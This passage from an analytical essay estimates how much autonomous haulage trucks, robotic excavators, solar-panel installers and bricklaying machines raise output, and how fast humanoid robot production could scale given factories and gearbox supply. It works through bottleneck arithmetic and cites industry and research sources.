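Maintenance is the largest opportunity for a general-purpose robot. Mechanics inspect and repair the trucks and change tyres that weigh several tonnes each. The jobs vary, and a given fault may appear only a few times a year, so a developer can't easily collect thousands of demonstrations of it. Automating haulage can add to this work, since trucks that run for more hours need more servicing. Some simpler chores are still manual. S&P Global (2023) showed workers cleaning solar panels by hand at a BHP iron-ore mine, a job that miners hoped to give to robots.

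Maintenance robots in mines today mostly do inspections. At Xiaobaodang, an underground coal mine in Shaanxi, wheeled and rail-mounted robots check a substation and a pump room every two hours for high temperatures and faulty switches. They replaced two attendants per shift, according to China Energy News (August 2026). When a robot finds a fault, a person presumably still has to fix it.

Remote control has saved more labour than these robots. At nearby Caojiatan, 20 to 30 people used to patrol a ten-kilometre conveyor belt, and now three to five watch it from the surface with cameras and robots. According to its chairman, the mine sends at most 200 people underground per production shift, compared with 500 to 600 at a conventional mine of the same capacity. It produces 25 million tonnes a year with fewer than 1,100 staff. But its main seam is ten metres thick, almost level and close to the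 surface, with very little gas, so a mine with worse geology couldn't match this just by buying the same machines.

New underground mines don't always start out automated. Epiroc's 2026 order for the Khoemacau copper mine in Botswana includes automation-ready drills, loaders and trucks, but Epiroc lists a remote-control system only for the loaders. The Chinese journal article *Green, safe, efficient and low-carbon development path of open-pit coal mines* lists unmanned-mine technology among the industry's main unsolved problems.

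### When the trucks aren't the bottleneck

A mine can't produce more than its slowest step allows. If digging, haulage and processing each have a capacity in tonnes per shift, output is the smallest of the three:

output = min(digging, haulage, processing)

*Deep learning for predicting hauling fleet production capacity under uncertainties* (2025) gives averages from a real open pit, where about 14 trucks and five shovels moved roughly 13,800 tonnes per shift. Suppose driverless trucks raise haulage capacity by 20%, the gain claimed at Yimin, and everything they carry goes to the processing plant. The other capacities in the table are assumptions.

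| Tonnes per shift | Trucks are the limit | Shovels have little to spare | Plant is already full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digging capacity | 18,000 | 14,500 | 18,000 |
| Processing capacity | 18,000 | 18,000 | 13,000 |
| Haulage, manned | 13,800 | 13,800 | 13,800 |
| Haulage, driverless | 16,560 | 16,560 | 16,560 |
| Output before | 13,800 | 13,800 | 13,000 |
| Output after | 16,560 | 14,500 | 13,000 |
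| Gain in output | 20% | 5% | none |

The same trucks raise output by 20%, 5% or not at all, depending on the mine. The mine with the full plant sells no more ore, but it still benefits because it needs only 11 trucks instead of 13 and no drivers. The mine in the middle column could get the rest of the gain by buying another shovel, if its pit has room to use one.

In practice the bottleneck changes over time. Tonnage at the real mine varied a lot, with a standard deviation of nearly half the average. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) lists rain, uneven ore and overloaded dispatchers among the causes of lost output. If the trucks are the bottleneck in only half of the shifts, a 20% gain in haulage raises average output by about 10% at most.

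Haulage may not be the only limit on output at the Roy Hill mine. The mine first reached its target rate of 55 million tonnes of ore a year in September 2017, according to Cummins' *Ramping Up at Roy Hill*, nearly four years before its first driverless trucks. The trucks now move material at a rate of about 240 million tonnes a year. Most of that must be waste rock, unless ore output has grown several times over. Moving waste faster uncovers ore sooner, but the ore still has to go through the plant and then by rail to the port.

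Chinese coal output fell by 1.7% in the first half of 2026, to 2.37 billion tonnes, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in June 2026* (2026), while mines added about 1,500 driverless trucks. Open pits produce only a quarter of the country's coal, and demand and government policy also affect output, so the trucks could have raised capacity without raising output. The national figures are consistent with mines using the trucks mainly to replace drivers.

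Metal mines matter more for the feedback loop, because robots, motors and power lines all need copper. In May 2026 EACON deployed 60 driverless trucks at the Julong copper mine in Tibet, more than 5,000 metres above sea level, where drivers must be hard to recruit. If a driver shortage was limiting the mine's copper output, the trucks should raise it until the shovels or the processing plant reach their limits. Any gain will shrink as the mine uses up its richest ore and has to move more rock for each tonne of copper.

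## Construction: earthmoving machines and solar-panel installers

Digging on a building site is much like digging in a mine, but a mine can use the same maps, networks and safety tests for decades, while a construction crew may leave a site after a few months. Construction contributes more directly to the feedback loop than loading car panels or testing tablets does, because every new power plant, data centre and factory has to be built.

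### Why building sites are hard for robots

Robots learn fastest when they can repeat one task in one place, and building sites rarely allow that. Sites differ in size, slope, soil and the position of pipes and cables, and the ground changes every day as crews dig. The United States also has about 20,000 jurisdictions that issue building permits, each with its own requirements, according to Potter's *Labor Productivity in Construction* (2025).

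The market is also small, at least by the number of identical products. Americans build about a million single-family homes a year, but they buy about 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans.

Construction trades depend on one another. Electricians can't wire a wall before carpenters frame it, and framing it a day sooner saves no time if the electricians can't come earlier. A main contractor usually hires a separate firm for each trade, and the firms work from sparse drawings and rely on shared habits to fill the gaps. A new method needs extra design work and training, and it can push a project far over budget if it goes wrong. Potter explains the industry's slow progress mainly by the difficulty of improving one step without adding costs to another.

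Robots do better in factories than on building sites, but factory-built housing hasn't produced large savings. The manufacturer has to split the building into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen them for the journey and join them on site. It can usually sell only to customers within about a day's drive.

### Half a century of weak productivity

Labour productivity in American construction was about the same in 2023 as in 1948, while productivity in the whole economy more than tripled, according to Yeh's *Five Decades of Decline* (2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond brief. Construction productivity fell by more than 30% between 1970 and 2020. Goolsbee and Syverson, using value added per worker, put the fall at about 40%.

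Some of this decline may come from how statisticians adjust for inflation. If houses get better and the price index treats the improvement as a price rise, measured output is too low. The largest estimate Yeh cites is that unmeasured quality improvements lowered measured productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points a year. Adding that back would turn a 30% fall over 50 years into one of about 10%, so construction would still lag far behind other industries.

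Physical measures, which need no price index, also show little progress. According to Potter, building 100 square feet of house took 85 hours of labour in 1962 and takes about 86.5 today, although today's house has better insulation and more bathrooms. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues found in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated* (2026) that homes built per worker rose quickly between 1940 and 1970 and then fell sharply. They blame local land-use rules, which keep projects and therefore firms small. Small firms would also have less work over which to spread the cost of a robot.

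Industrial buildings, the category that includes factories, seem to be a large exception. Labor productivity in constructing them rose 45.7% in 2023 and 16% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Labor Productivity* (2025). Over the two years, output rose 74% and hours rose only 3%.

But these figures leave out subcontractors' hours. IIBEC's *BLS Study Touts Construction Productivity* reports that, in an earlier study by the bureau, subcontractors did 84.9% of the work in industrial construction. If that share still held in 2022 and subcontractors' hours then grew as fast as output, productivity across all workers rose by about 7%, not 69%. Robots probably explain little of the rise in any case, because the autonomous machines described below have so far done only a small amount of work.

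### Excavators with empty cabs

Former engineers from Waymo, the robotaxi company, founded Bedrock Robotics in San Francisco in 2024. The company fits excavators with sensors that cover every direction and a computer that controls the digging. A site manager sets the plan, and software trained on tens of thousands of hours of field data works out the movements. The machine stops if a person or object gets too close, and alerts Bedrock's staff if it makes no progress.

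Bedrock Robotics' largest documented job was on a 130-acre site in the American Southwest, where the contractor Sundt was preparing the ground for a factory that will serve the energy industry. Bedrock announced in November 2025 that its machines had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock there under human supervision. Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*, and Sundt's project manager said Bedrock's excavators were about 10% of "our utilization out there". If I assume an excavator moves 250 cubic yards an hour, one machine would take about 22 days to move 65,000 cubic yards on the site's 12-hour schedule.

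People drove the trucks that the excavators loaded. Mines have mostly done the reverse, using driverless trucks and human-operated shovels. If one excavator loads four trucks, removing its operator cuts the crew from five people to four. Automating the trucks would save much more labor, and Bedrock plans to extend its system to dump trucks, bulldozers and loaders.

Since mid-August 2026, Bedrock's excavators have done paid work with nobody in the cab. The first jobs were a water treatment plant in Nevada, again with Sundt, and two large earthmoving projects with the contractors Champion Site Prep and Zachry. News reports often cite 1.2 million cubic yards for Zachry's project, but The Rundown's *Bedrock's autonomous excavators target construction's operator shortage* notes that this is the size of the whole project, and that Bedrock hasn't shown how much of it the machines moved.

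So far the excavators have done the rough part of the job, such as clearing land and making the first cuts before more detailed digging. Bedrock's chief technology officer said the company was using only new machines that it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters (Oitzman 2026, *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*). Bedrock hopes to run on contractors' own excavators by the end of the year, which would better test its claim that it can install the kit in a day.

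Investors put another $600 million into Bedrock in October, at a valuation of $4.1 billion. Part of the money will pay for field teams that keep the machines running, according to *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026). The labour the system saves will depend on how many excavators each team can look after. Bedrock hasn't published that number, an hourly output, a price or a count of interventions.

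Contractors may buy these machines mainly because they can't find operators. Bedrock says an excavator takes five years or more to master. In a September survey by two industry bodies, which The Rundown cites, 42% of contractors said labour shortages had delayed projects. Boris Sofman, Bedrock's chief executive, told ENR that "a lot of jobs just don't get done" for this reason. If he is right, the machines add capacity. But 37% of contractors in the same survey had cut their workforce by at least 5%, so some have no shortage of people.

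Built Robotics, an older American company, focuses on solar farms, where crews dig the same kind of trench and drive the same kind of steel post thousands of times. Bechtel, a large construction company, has used Built's excavators to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas, and has used autonomous pile drivers on other projects. Built claims more than 20,000 hours of autonomous work, according to Sacra's *Bedrock main rival to Gravis*. Ten operators work roughly that many hours in a year.

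### A hundred megawatts of solar panels

Solar farms suit robots better than most construction sites because the ground is open, the rows are long and one plant needs hundreds of thousands of nearly identical panels. Each panel weighs 75 to 100 pounds, so lifting them all day injures people.

The American power company AES developed a solar-panel installation robot called Maximo and has since turned the project into a separate company. The robot carries panels between the rows on an eight-wheeled tracked base, and its arm picks up each one and puts it in place, according to heise online's *Maximo robots install solar modules almost twice as fast as humans*. Technicians work beside it.

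In March 2026 Maximo completed 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, a solar farm that AES is building in California, partly to supply Amazon's data centres. It started with one robot and ended with four. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) gives the company's figures:

| | Maximo at Bellefield |
| --- | --- |
| Robot's speed | more than one panel a minute |
| Panels per shift | 400 to 500 |
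| Panels per person per hour | up to 24, "nearly double" manual work in the region |
| Time for a crew to reach full speed | weeks, compared with two to three months |
| Installation cycles recorded | 180,000 |

These numbers are fairly consistent. Dividing 100 megawatts by 180,000 cycles gives 556 watts a panel, which is a normal panel size for a large solar farm. The 400 to 500 panels a shift are presumably for each robot, because a robot placing one a minute would install that many in about seven or eight hours.

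At 24 panels an hour per person, installing 180,000 panels takes 7,500 hours of work. If "nearly double" means that manual crews install about 13 panels an hour per person, they would need 13,800 hours. The robots therefore saved about 6,300 hours, or roughly three people's work for a year. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that union technicians did the work. If each hour of their work costs $60, the saving is about $380,000, or less than $100,000 per robot. This estimate is optimistic because 24 panels an hour was the crews' best rate. AES used to advertise that Maximo would install panels at 50% less cost, but neither company has published what the robots cost to build and run.

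A robot that worked all year would do better. At 450 panels a shift and 250 shifts a year, it would save about $240,000 annually, so it could pay for itself within two years if it cost less than $480,000, including maintenance. To work that many shifts, it would have to move between sites without long gaps.

Nick Hegeman, Maximo's chief commercial officer, says that a simple change in panel type once required a new development cycle that could take years, and that data from the Bellefield project now makes it much easier to adapt. Maximo went through four versions of its technology at Bellefield, so the company was still developing the robot while using it there.

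Progress has been slower than AES planned. CleanTechnica's *More Solar Power 2x Faster With Maximo Robots* (2026) reports that in August 2024 Maximo had installed about 10 megawatts and was expected to reach 100 by the end of 2025, which it did about three months late. AES also spoke of Maximo helping to build up to 5,000 megawatts within three years, but after about 20 months it had completed 2% of that.

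Still, about 700 robots could install all the large-scale solar that the US government expects developers to add in 2026, a record 43,300 megawatts. This assumes panels the size of Bellefield's, 112,500 panels a year for each robot, and work spread evenly over the year.

Other companies' solar robots have mostly done small trials, according to Hegeman, who has an interest in saying so. He says that in a typical deployment, one robot installs between a couple of hundred and 1,000 panels. Robots also do other jobs on solar farms. ENR reports that autonomous loaders made by Moog brought panels to the installers at a site in western New York.

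### Why a bricklaying robot didn't make buildings cheap

Engineers have tried to automate bricklaying since at least the 1990s. The best-known machine is SAM, short for Semi-Automated Mason, which the American company Construction Robotics introduced around 2015. Early reports put its output at 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, and later claims went up to 3,000, compared with about 500 for a mason. Yet builders still lay nearly all bricks by hand.

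SAM needed a mason beside it to smooth the joints and build the corners and other awkward parts. It laid 1,200 bricks a day, about as many as 2.4 masons, so it freed only one or two people. Because a crew had to spend time setting it up, it was worthwhile only on long, straight walls. Construction Robotics also sells a much simpler device that holds the weight of a heavy block while a mason guides it into place.

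The Australian company FBR developed Hadrian X, a truck with a long arm that lays large blocks and bonds them with adhesive instead of mortar. Changing the material can make the robot's job easier, but it can also make the builder's job harder, because most new building systems need tests at a major laboratory before professionals will specify them, according to Potter, and a new provision can take years to reach the building codes.

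Even a perfect bricklaying robot would have a limited effect on prices, because bricklaying is a small part of the cost of a building:

saving on the project = task's share of project cost × share of the task's cost that the robot removes

A robot that does a task accounting for 5% of a house's construction cost can cut that cost by at most 5%, however fast it works. Construction makes up about 60% of the price of a new American house, so the buyer would pay at most about 3% less. Bricklaying wouldn't become free, because the builder would still have to buy the bricks. Potter estimates that labour and materials each make up about half the cost of building a house. If the same split holds for a brick wall, halving the masons' hours would cut the wall's cost by a quarter.

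The table applies the formula to the other machines. The solar-panel calculation uses the labour estimate above and an assumed solar-farm cost of $1 a watt. The shares for bricks and earthmoving are also assumptions. The savings do not account for the cost of the robot.

| Task | Share of project cost | Share of the task's cost saved | Saving on the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brick walls, completely free | 5% | 100% | 5% |
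| Brick walls, half the masons' hours | 5% | 25% | 1.25% |
| Earthmoving, no excavator operators | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Installing solar panels, Maximo's best rate | 0.8% | 46% | 0.4% |

The same arithmetic is the strongest argument for general-purpose robots in construction. If robots did all the work on site for nothing, a house would cost half as much to build. Automating all that work with specialised machines would take dozens of them, each with its own supplier and workflow. Hegeman says that a contractor who has never used robots couldn't integrate ten such suppliers at once. One robot that could frame, wire and paint would avoid this problem, but no company seems to have published a record of one doing several trades on a paid job.

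### Have the machines shortened any project?

No company has published evidence that any of these machines made a power plant, data centre or factory open sooner. Such evidence would require a comparison with a similar project or at least with the original schedule, and even that is difficult because the machines have had only a small share of the work on projects so far. Bedrock moved about a tenth of the earth on Sundt's site. At Bellefield, Maximo was to build about 15% of the second phase, according to The Robot Report, so other crews mostly determined when the phase was finished.

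A faster step shortens a project only if later work is waiting for it. Later work often waits for earthmoving, since crews can't pour foundations until the ground is ready. Suppose earthmoving takes ten weeks of an 80-week factory project, and excavators that also work at night cut it to six. The factory opens 5% sooner if someone drives the trucks at night and the foundation crew can come four weeks early. Sofman told Construction Dive in August that Bedrock could shorten schedules as it expanded into night work and automated more kinds of machine, so the shorter schedules are still a plan.

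Panel installation is less likely to delay a solar farm because it can overlap with other work, such as driving posts and laying cable. The four Maximo robots could install about 1,800 panels, or one megawatt, in a nine-hour shift. This would take about eight people at the crews' best rate, compared with about 15 installing by hand, so the robots speed up the project only if the builder can't find seven more installers. Maximo's shorter training time may matter more, because saving a month or two at the start could bring the whole schedule forward, but the company hasn't published a schedule showing this.

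Finishing a data centre's foundations a month early won't help it open sooner if it is still waiting for transformers. NDTV Profit's *Two Years After It Started, Self-Driving Excavators Venture Bedrock Robotics Is Worth* reports that the Arizona contractor Haydon plans to use Bedrock's machines on data centres and advanced factories. Those projects could provide the first useful comparison if Haydon publishes how long the earthworks took and when the next crew could start.

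## Robot factories: how fast output can grow and how much robots help

About 700 robots like Maximo could install a year's worth of large American solar farms, but those robots must be built first. Factories now make industrial arms by the hundred thousand and humanoids by the thousand, and output of both is growing. Robots have helped build robots for decades, but the recent growth in humanoid output seems to come much more from new factories, investors' money and bought-in parts than from robot labour.

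### Five million industrial robots and several thousand humanoids

Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number in use rose by 9%, or about 410,000, to 5 million, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

China installed 354,000 of the new robots and the United States 38,500. IFR expects worldwide installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year, which would double them in about ten years. Growth isn't steady. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, 2% below the record from two years earlier, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025).

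Estimates of humanoid output in 2025 range from 7,000 to 18,000 robots. The lowest is from IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). This was IFR's first count of humanoids, and it includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres that are intended for commercial and professional work. The height limit excludes Unitree's popular G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall.

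AGIBOT's *智元第15,000台機械人量產下線* (2026) reports that the market research firm Omdia credited AgiBot with 5,168 shipments, or 39% of the world market. Those figures imply a world total of about 13,000, but City News Service puts Chinese shipments alone at 18,000.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids. They also compare humanoids with other kinds of robot:

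| Robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the world would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this very speculative, because output is easy to double when it starts at a few hundred robots and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more, since people buy quadrupeds for jobs such as inspection and security.

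### Built, shipped and at work

AgiBot's output has been flat in 2026, at about 5,000 robots every three months. The company had built 5,000 robots by the end of 2025 and announced its 10,000th on 30 March 2026, its 15,000th on 28 June and its 20,000th on 24 September. In March, AGIBOT (2026) described an "exponential growth curve". If output had doubled every six months from its first-quarter level, AgiBot would have built about 22,000 robots in the first nine months of the year instead of 15,000.

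AgiBot would have had to build robots more than four times as fast from late September as it did over the summer to reach even 40,000, the low end of its forecast for 2026.

The 15,000th robot went to a Nanchang factory run by the manufacturer Hprose, where AgiBot had been testing G2s on loading work since December, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). The 20,000th went to the theme park in Zhuhai.

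Roughly 5% of the 20,000 robots AgiBot has built may do ordinary paid work, judging by its June forecast of just over 1,000 deliveries to factories, warehouses and commercial services. The share could be higher, because the forecast may not include robots AgiBot delivered earlier.

Other makers' output is also a poor measure of how much work their robots do. Omdia put Unitree's 2025 shipments at about 4,200 humanoids and UBTech's at about 1,000, though Unitree claims more than 5,500. Several of UBTech's largest orders that year came from centres that collect training data. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies gathering data bought many of the 7,000 humanoids the IFR counted. Carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants", she said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions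 in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

The steepest recent rise came from PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of "personal robots" for homes, shops and education. The company went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in 14 days (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). However, household robots don't add to factory capacity.

Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on lines that replaced those for its Model S and Model X cars. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla gave no production count or price. The first robots will practise tasks and collect data in a programme called Optimus Academy before working in Tesla's own factories. Tesla plans to put 10,000 to 20,000 robots through the programme, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026).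 That could be about as many humanoids as the whole world built in 2025.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants the company to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is just over a million a year, more than 60 times the world's 2025 output. But Musk told investors that the robot's AI, reliability and working life need to improve, and that Tesla would start delivering robots to other companies only around the end of 2027.

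### What wartime factories suggest about speed

If robots became able to do most manual work, demand would jump. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could then grow by looking at earlier surges in demand. For each one, they compare how much output multiplied in a year before and after the surge. The last column divides one by the other:

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration (calculated) |
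| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

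They use an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. We can reproduce their estimate for humanoids in four steps:

1. Assume that the surge comes at the end of 2027, when companies are making 200,000 humanoids a year.
2. Assume that humanoid output would by then be doubling every nine months instead of every six. Doubling every nine months means multiplying by 2.52 a year.
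3. Multiply 2.52 by 1.4 and by 2.2 to get the yearly multipliers after the surge, 3.5 and 5.5.
4. Apply these for three years. Output reaches about 9 million a year with the lower multiplier and 34 million with the higher one, close to the published range of 10 to 30 million.

The result depends heavily on which wars and products we compare robots with. Using the acceleration for drones gives about 5 million humanoids a year, while using the one for rubber gives more than 300 million. The assumed nine-month doubling time also matters a lot, because even without any surge it would raise output from 200,000 to 3.2 million in three years.

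Wartime production growth may overstate or understate how fast robot output could grow. Governments in wartime could order car plants to make tanks, a power no robot company has. But robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more to buyers than any product in the table, so manufacturers could raise more money and would try harder to remove bottlenecks.

### New factories take months in China and years elsewhere

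The historical comparison doesn't show what would hold robot makers back, so Denain and Rivière also estimate how quickly companies could get factories and parts. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, though ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

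In the West, converting a car plant is faster than building a new one. Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. At Tesla's Fremont plant, the last Model S and Model X left the line in early May 2026, and Tesla announced the start of production of its Optimus humanoid robot about five and a half months later. Fremont is still in what Tesla calls an early ramp, so reaching full output will take longer than the conversion did.

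Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space humanoids would need from RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year, but it makes only about 150 to 500. They assume it could reach 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

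They estimate that 40,000 people could build those factories and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the operating staff would spend 8 to 24 hours on each robot. RoboFab, by contrast, plans for 500 staff, who would spend 100 hours on each robot at the full target and 167 hours at the discounted one. At 167 hours, the 20 factories would need more than 800,000 people to run them. Large factories usually need fewer workers per unit, but nobody has run a humanoid factory at this scale, so the lower estimates are guesses.

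### Gearboxes are the tightest limit

A robot also needs enough of every part. Denain and Rivière took the world's yearly output of each important component and divided it by the number in a typical humanoid. The table shows how many humanoids a year each part would allow if every one made went into humanoids:

| Component | Humanoids a year |
| --- | --- |
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
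| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Reducers are compact gearboxes that trade an electric motor's speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The robot in the study has six planetary reducers in joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal ones in joints such as the elbows. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, enough of each for about 500,000 robots. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that humanoids would hardly affect the supply.

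The practical limit today is below 500,000, because other machines need reducers too. Industrial arms use cycloidal reducers in their heavier joints, so much of the supply presumably goes into the 600,000 industrial robots factories install each year. A rush to build humanoids could therefore raise the price of industrial arms, including those that make humanoid parts.

More dexterous hands would tighten the limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that the current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised units that move a joint) in each hand. At Fremont's planned million robots a year, Tesla would need 100 million actuators a year for hands alone. Suppliers make about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, the type of gear that can fit in fingers, but most of those are too big. 易 reports that Tesla considers the hands the hardest part of the hardware, partly because of their custom gears. Robots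 with simple grippers avoid this problem and may be good enough for warehouses and light manufacturing.

Japanese companies such as Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems long dominated precision reducers. Chinese competitors now accept lower margins, invest heavily and work close to the robot makers, so they can change designs quickly. Reducers need precision of a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is much easier to achieve than the precision chips need. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it ten to thirty times. An expansion that big would also need many more machines to cut and grind the gears, and their count of robot parts doesn't include those machines.

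Putting factories and parts together gives lower numbers than the wartime comparison. The estimates are yearly production rates at the end of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027:

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Near or beyond the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
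| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years for fast growth in humanoid output. Drone output would rise sooner because small workshops can make drones. The Straits Times reports that Bank of America, which does not assume such a surge, forecasts 1.2 million humanoid shipments in 2030.

All these estimates assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers do the work. Denain and Rivière leave out any speedup from robots assembling other robots, building factories and making components, because they expect it only after the first few waves of capable robots.

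### Which steps robots do now

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial arms, has used robots to make robots for decades. According to press accounts from the early 2000s, arms at its site near Mount Fuji built about 50 robots a day and ran for up to 30 days without supervision. Fifty a day is about 18,000 a year. Fanuc also makes its own servo motors, so its production covers more than final assembly.

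Factories that can run unattended still need people. In the LessWrong discussion *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, one participant describes a mostly automated plant where machines commonly ran for six hours or more without anyone touching them, though some parts of the line needed frequent attention. People also have to design the line, repair it and change it when the product changes. Humanoid robots change often, and Figure, for example, quickly retired its second model.

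Figure announced its BotQ factory in March 2025, with a first line designed for up to 12,000 humanoids a year. It planned to have its own humanoids help on the line, partly by moving material between stations. It also said its supply chain could grow to 3 million actuators, enough for 100,000 robots, over four years. Figure designs its actuators and hands itself but depends on suppliers for many of the parts inside them.

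The biggest time saving Figure reported at its BotQ factory came from ordinary machines. Some parts that had taken more than a week to machine took under 20 seconds with steel moulds. Each mould can shape only one part, but it becomes worthwhile once a company makes thousands of identical robots. Humanoids carrying those parts between stations would save only some of the time workers spend walking.

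UBTech builds its Walker S2 factory humanoid in Liuzhou, China, and reports that the robot is 30 to 50% as productive as a human. If it used the robots in its own factory, it would need two or three for each worker they replaced on the same shift. They could also do only some of the work, because fitting cables and gears inside a robot's arm requires much more dexterity than the tote carrying and machine loading that humanoids do elsewhere.

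Tesla intends Optimus to work in its factories, but it hasn't yet shown robots building other robots at volume. Its Academy robots could help indirectly, because the data they collect may make later robots better workers. That would help production only if the improved robots then took over jobs on the line or at suppliers.

Using robots for final assembly would not cut the price of a humanoid much. At $30 an hour, RoboFab's 167 hours of labour per robot cost about $5,000, or 2.5% of Digit's $200,000 price. For a $20,000 humanoid the same labour would be a quarter of the price, though a factory that sells at that price would presumably need far fewer hours. Most of the rest of the price goes on parts, development, equipment and profit. To reduce the cost of parts, robots would have to work at the companies that make gears, motors, sensors and castings.

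Those suppliers may not need humanoids. *Toward deep automation* argues that AI can greatly expand production without "hordes of robots building more robots", and calls the picture of humanoids simply replacing factory workers cartoonish. A gear factory already runs on cutting and grinding machines. Better software could let those machines adjust themselves, and a fixed arm could load them, as arms do in many plants. Machines would still be helping to make machines, but a count of humanoids would leave out this kind of automation.

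LessWrong participants discuss two ways to automate factories. One is to build a highly automated company that makes most of its own parts, and some think Tesla is the most likely to succeed at this. The other is to put humanoids into existing factories and gradually replace the workers. The second approach avoids redesigning every factory, but a humanoid that works at 40% of a person's speed slows the whole line if it is placed at the station that sets the line's pace.

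### Why rising shipments don't show a feedback loop

Production can grow very fast without robots. American tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, using human labor. During the war in Ukraine, makers of small drones went from working in improvised workshops to making more than 2 million drones a year, also mostly with human labor. Similar growth in humanoid robot shipments could come entirely from hiring more workers and buying more parts.

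Robots can also make robots without production growing fast. Robots have built other robots on Fanuc's lines for about 25 years, yet the world's output of robotic arms doubles only about every eight years. Fanuc could probably make many more arms if customers wanted them, but customers buy arms for jobs that arms do well, and the number of those jobs has grown slowly. A feedback loop requires robots to do a growing share of the work, and it requires demand for the extra robots, or at least for what they make.

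Optimus has no revenue yet, so Tesla pays for the Fremont line out of its other businesses and its reserves. Tesla's net profit fell 43% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of spending on AI and Optimus. In a self-sustaining loop, the robots' output would pay for more robots. Today investors and car buyers pay for them, so growth could stop if they lost interest, even if the factories had already shipped many robots.

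Suppose a plant makes 10,000 humanoids in one year with 500 workers and 40,000 the next year with 2,000 workers. Output has quadrupled, but each robot still takes 100 hours of human work. If the plant made the 40,000 with only 1,000 workers, each would take 50 hours, and robots might have done the work people no longer did. But using moulds, simplifying the design or buying finished arms from a supplier would produce the same fall. To tell whether robots caused it, we would need to know which jobs they took over and how many hours people worked at the suppliers.

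## Chips, servers and power equipment

Gearbox makers can expand fairly quickly because, as Denain and Rivière point out, cutting gears doesn't require clean rooms. The chips, servers and electricity that robots also need come from industries that are harder to expand. Chip plants have very little handling work left to automate. Server assembly still takes a lot of handwork, and Foxconn and Nvidia have begun trying robots on it. Large transformers also need skilled manual work, and customers wait years for them.

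### Chip plants already move their own wafers

A chip plant builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each layer goes roughly like this:

1. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another covers the film with a light-sensitive coating.
2. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating.
3. A developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the film underneath.
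4. Other machines clean, polish and measure the wafer before the next layer.

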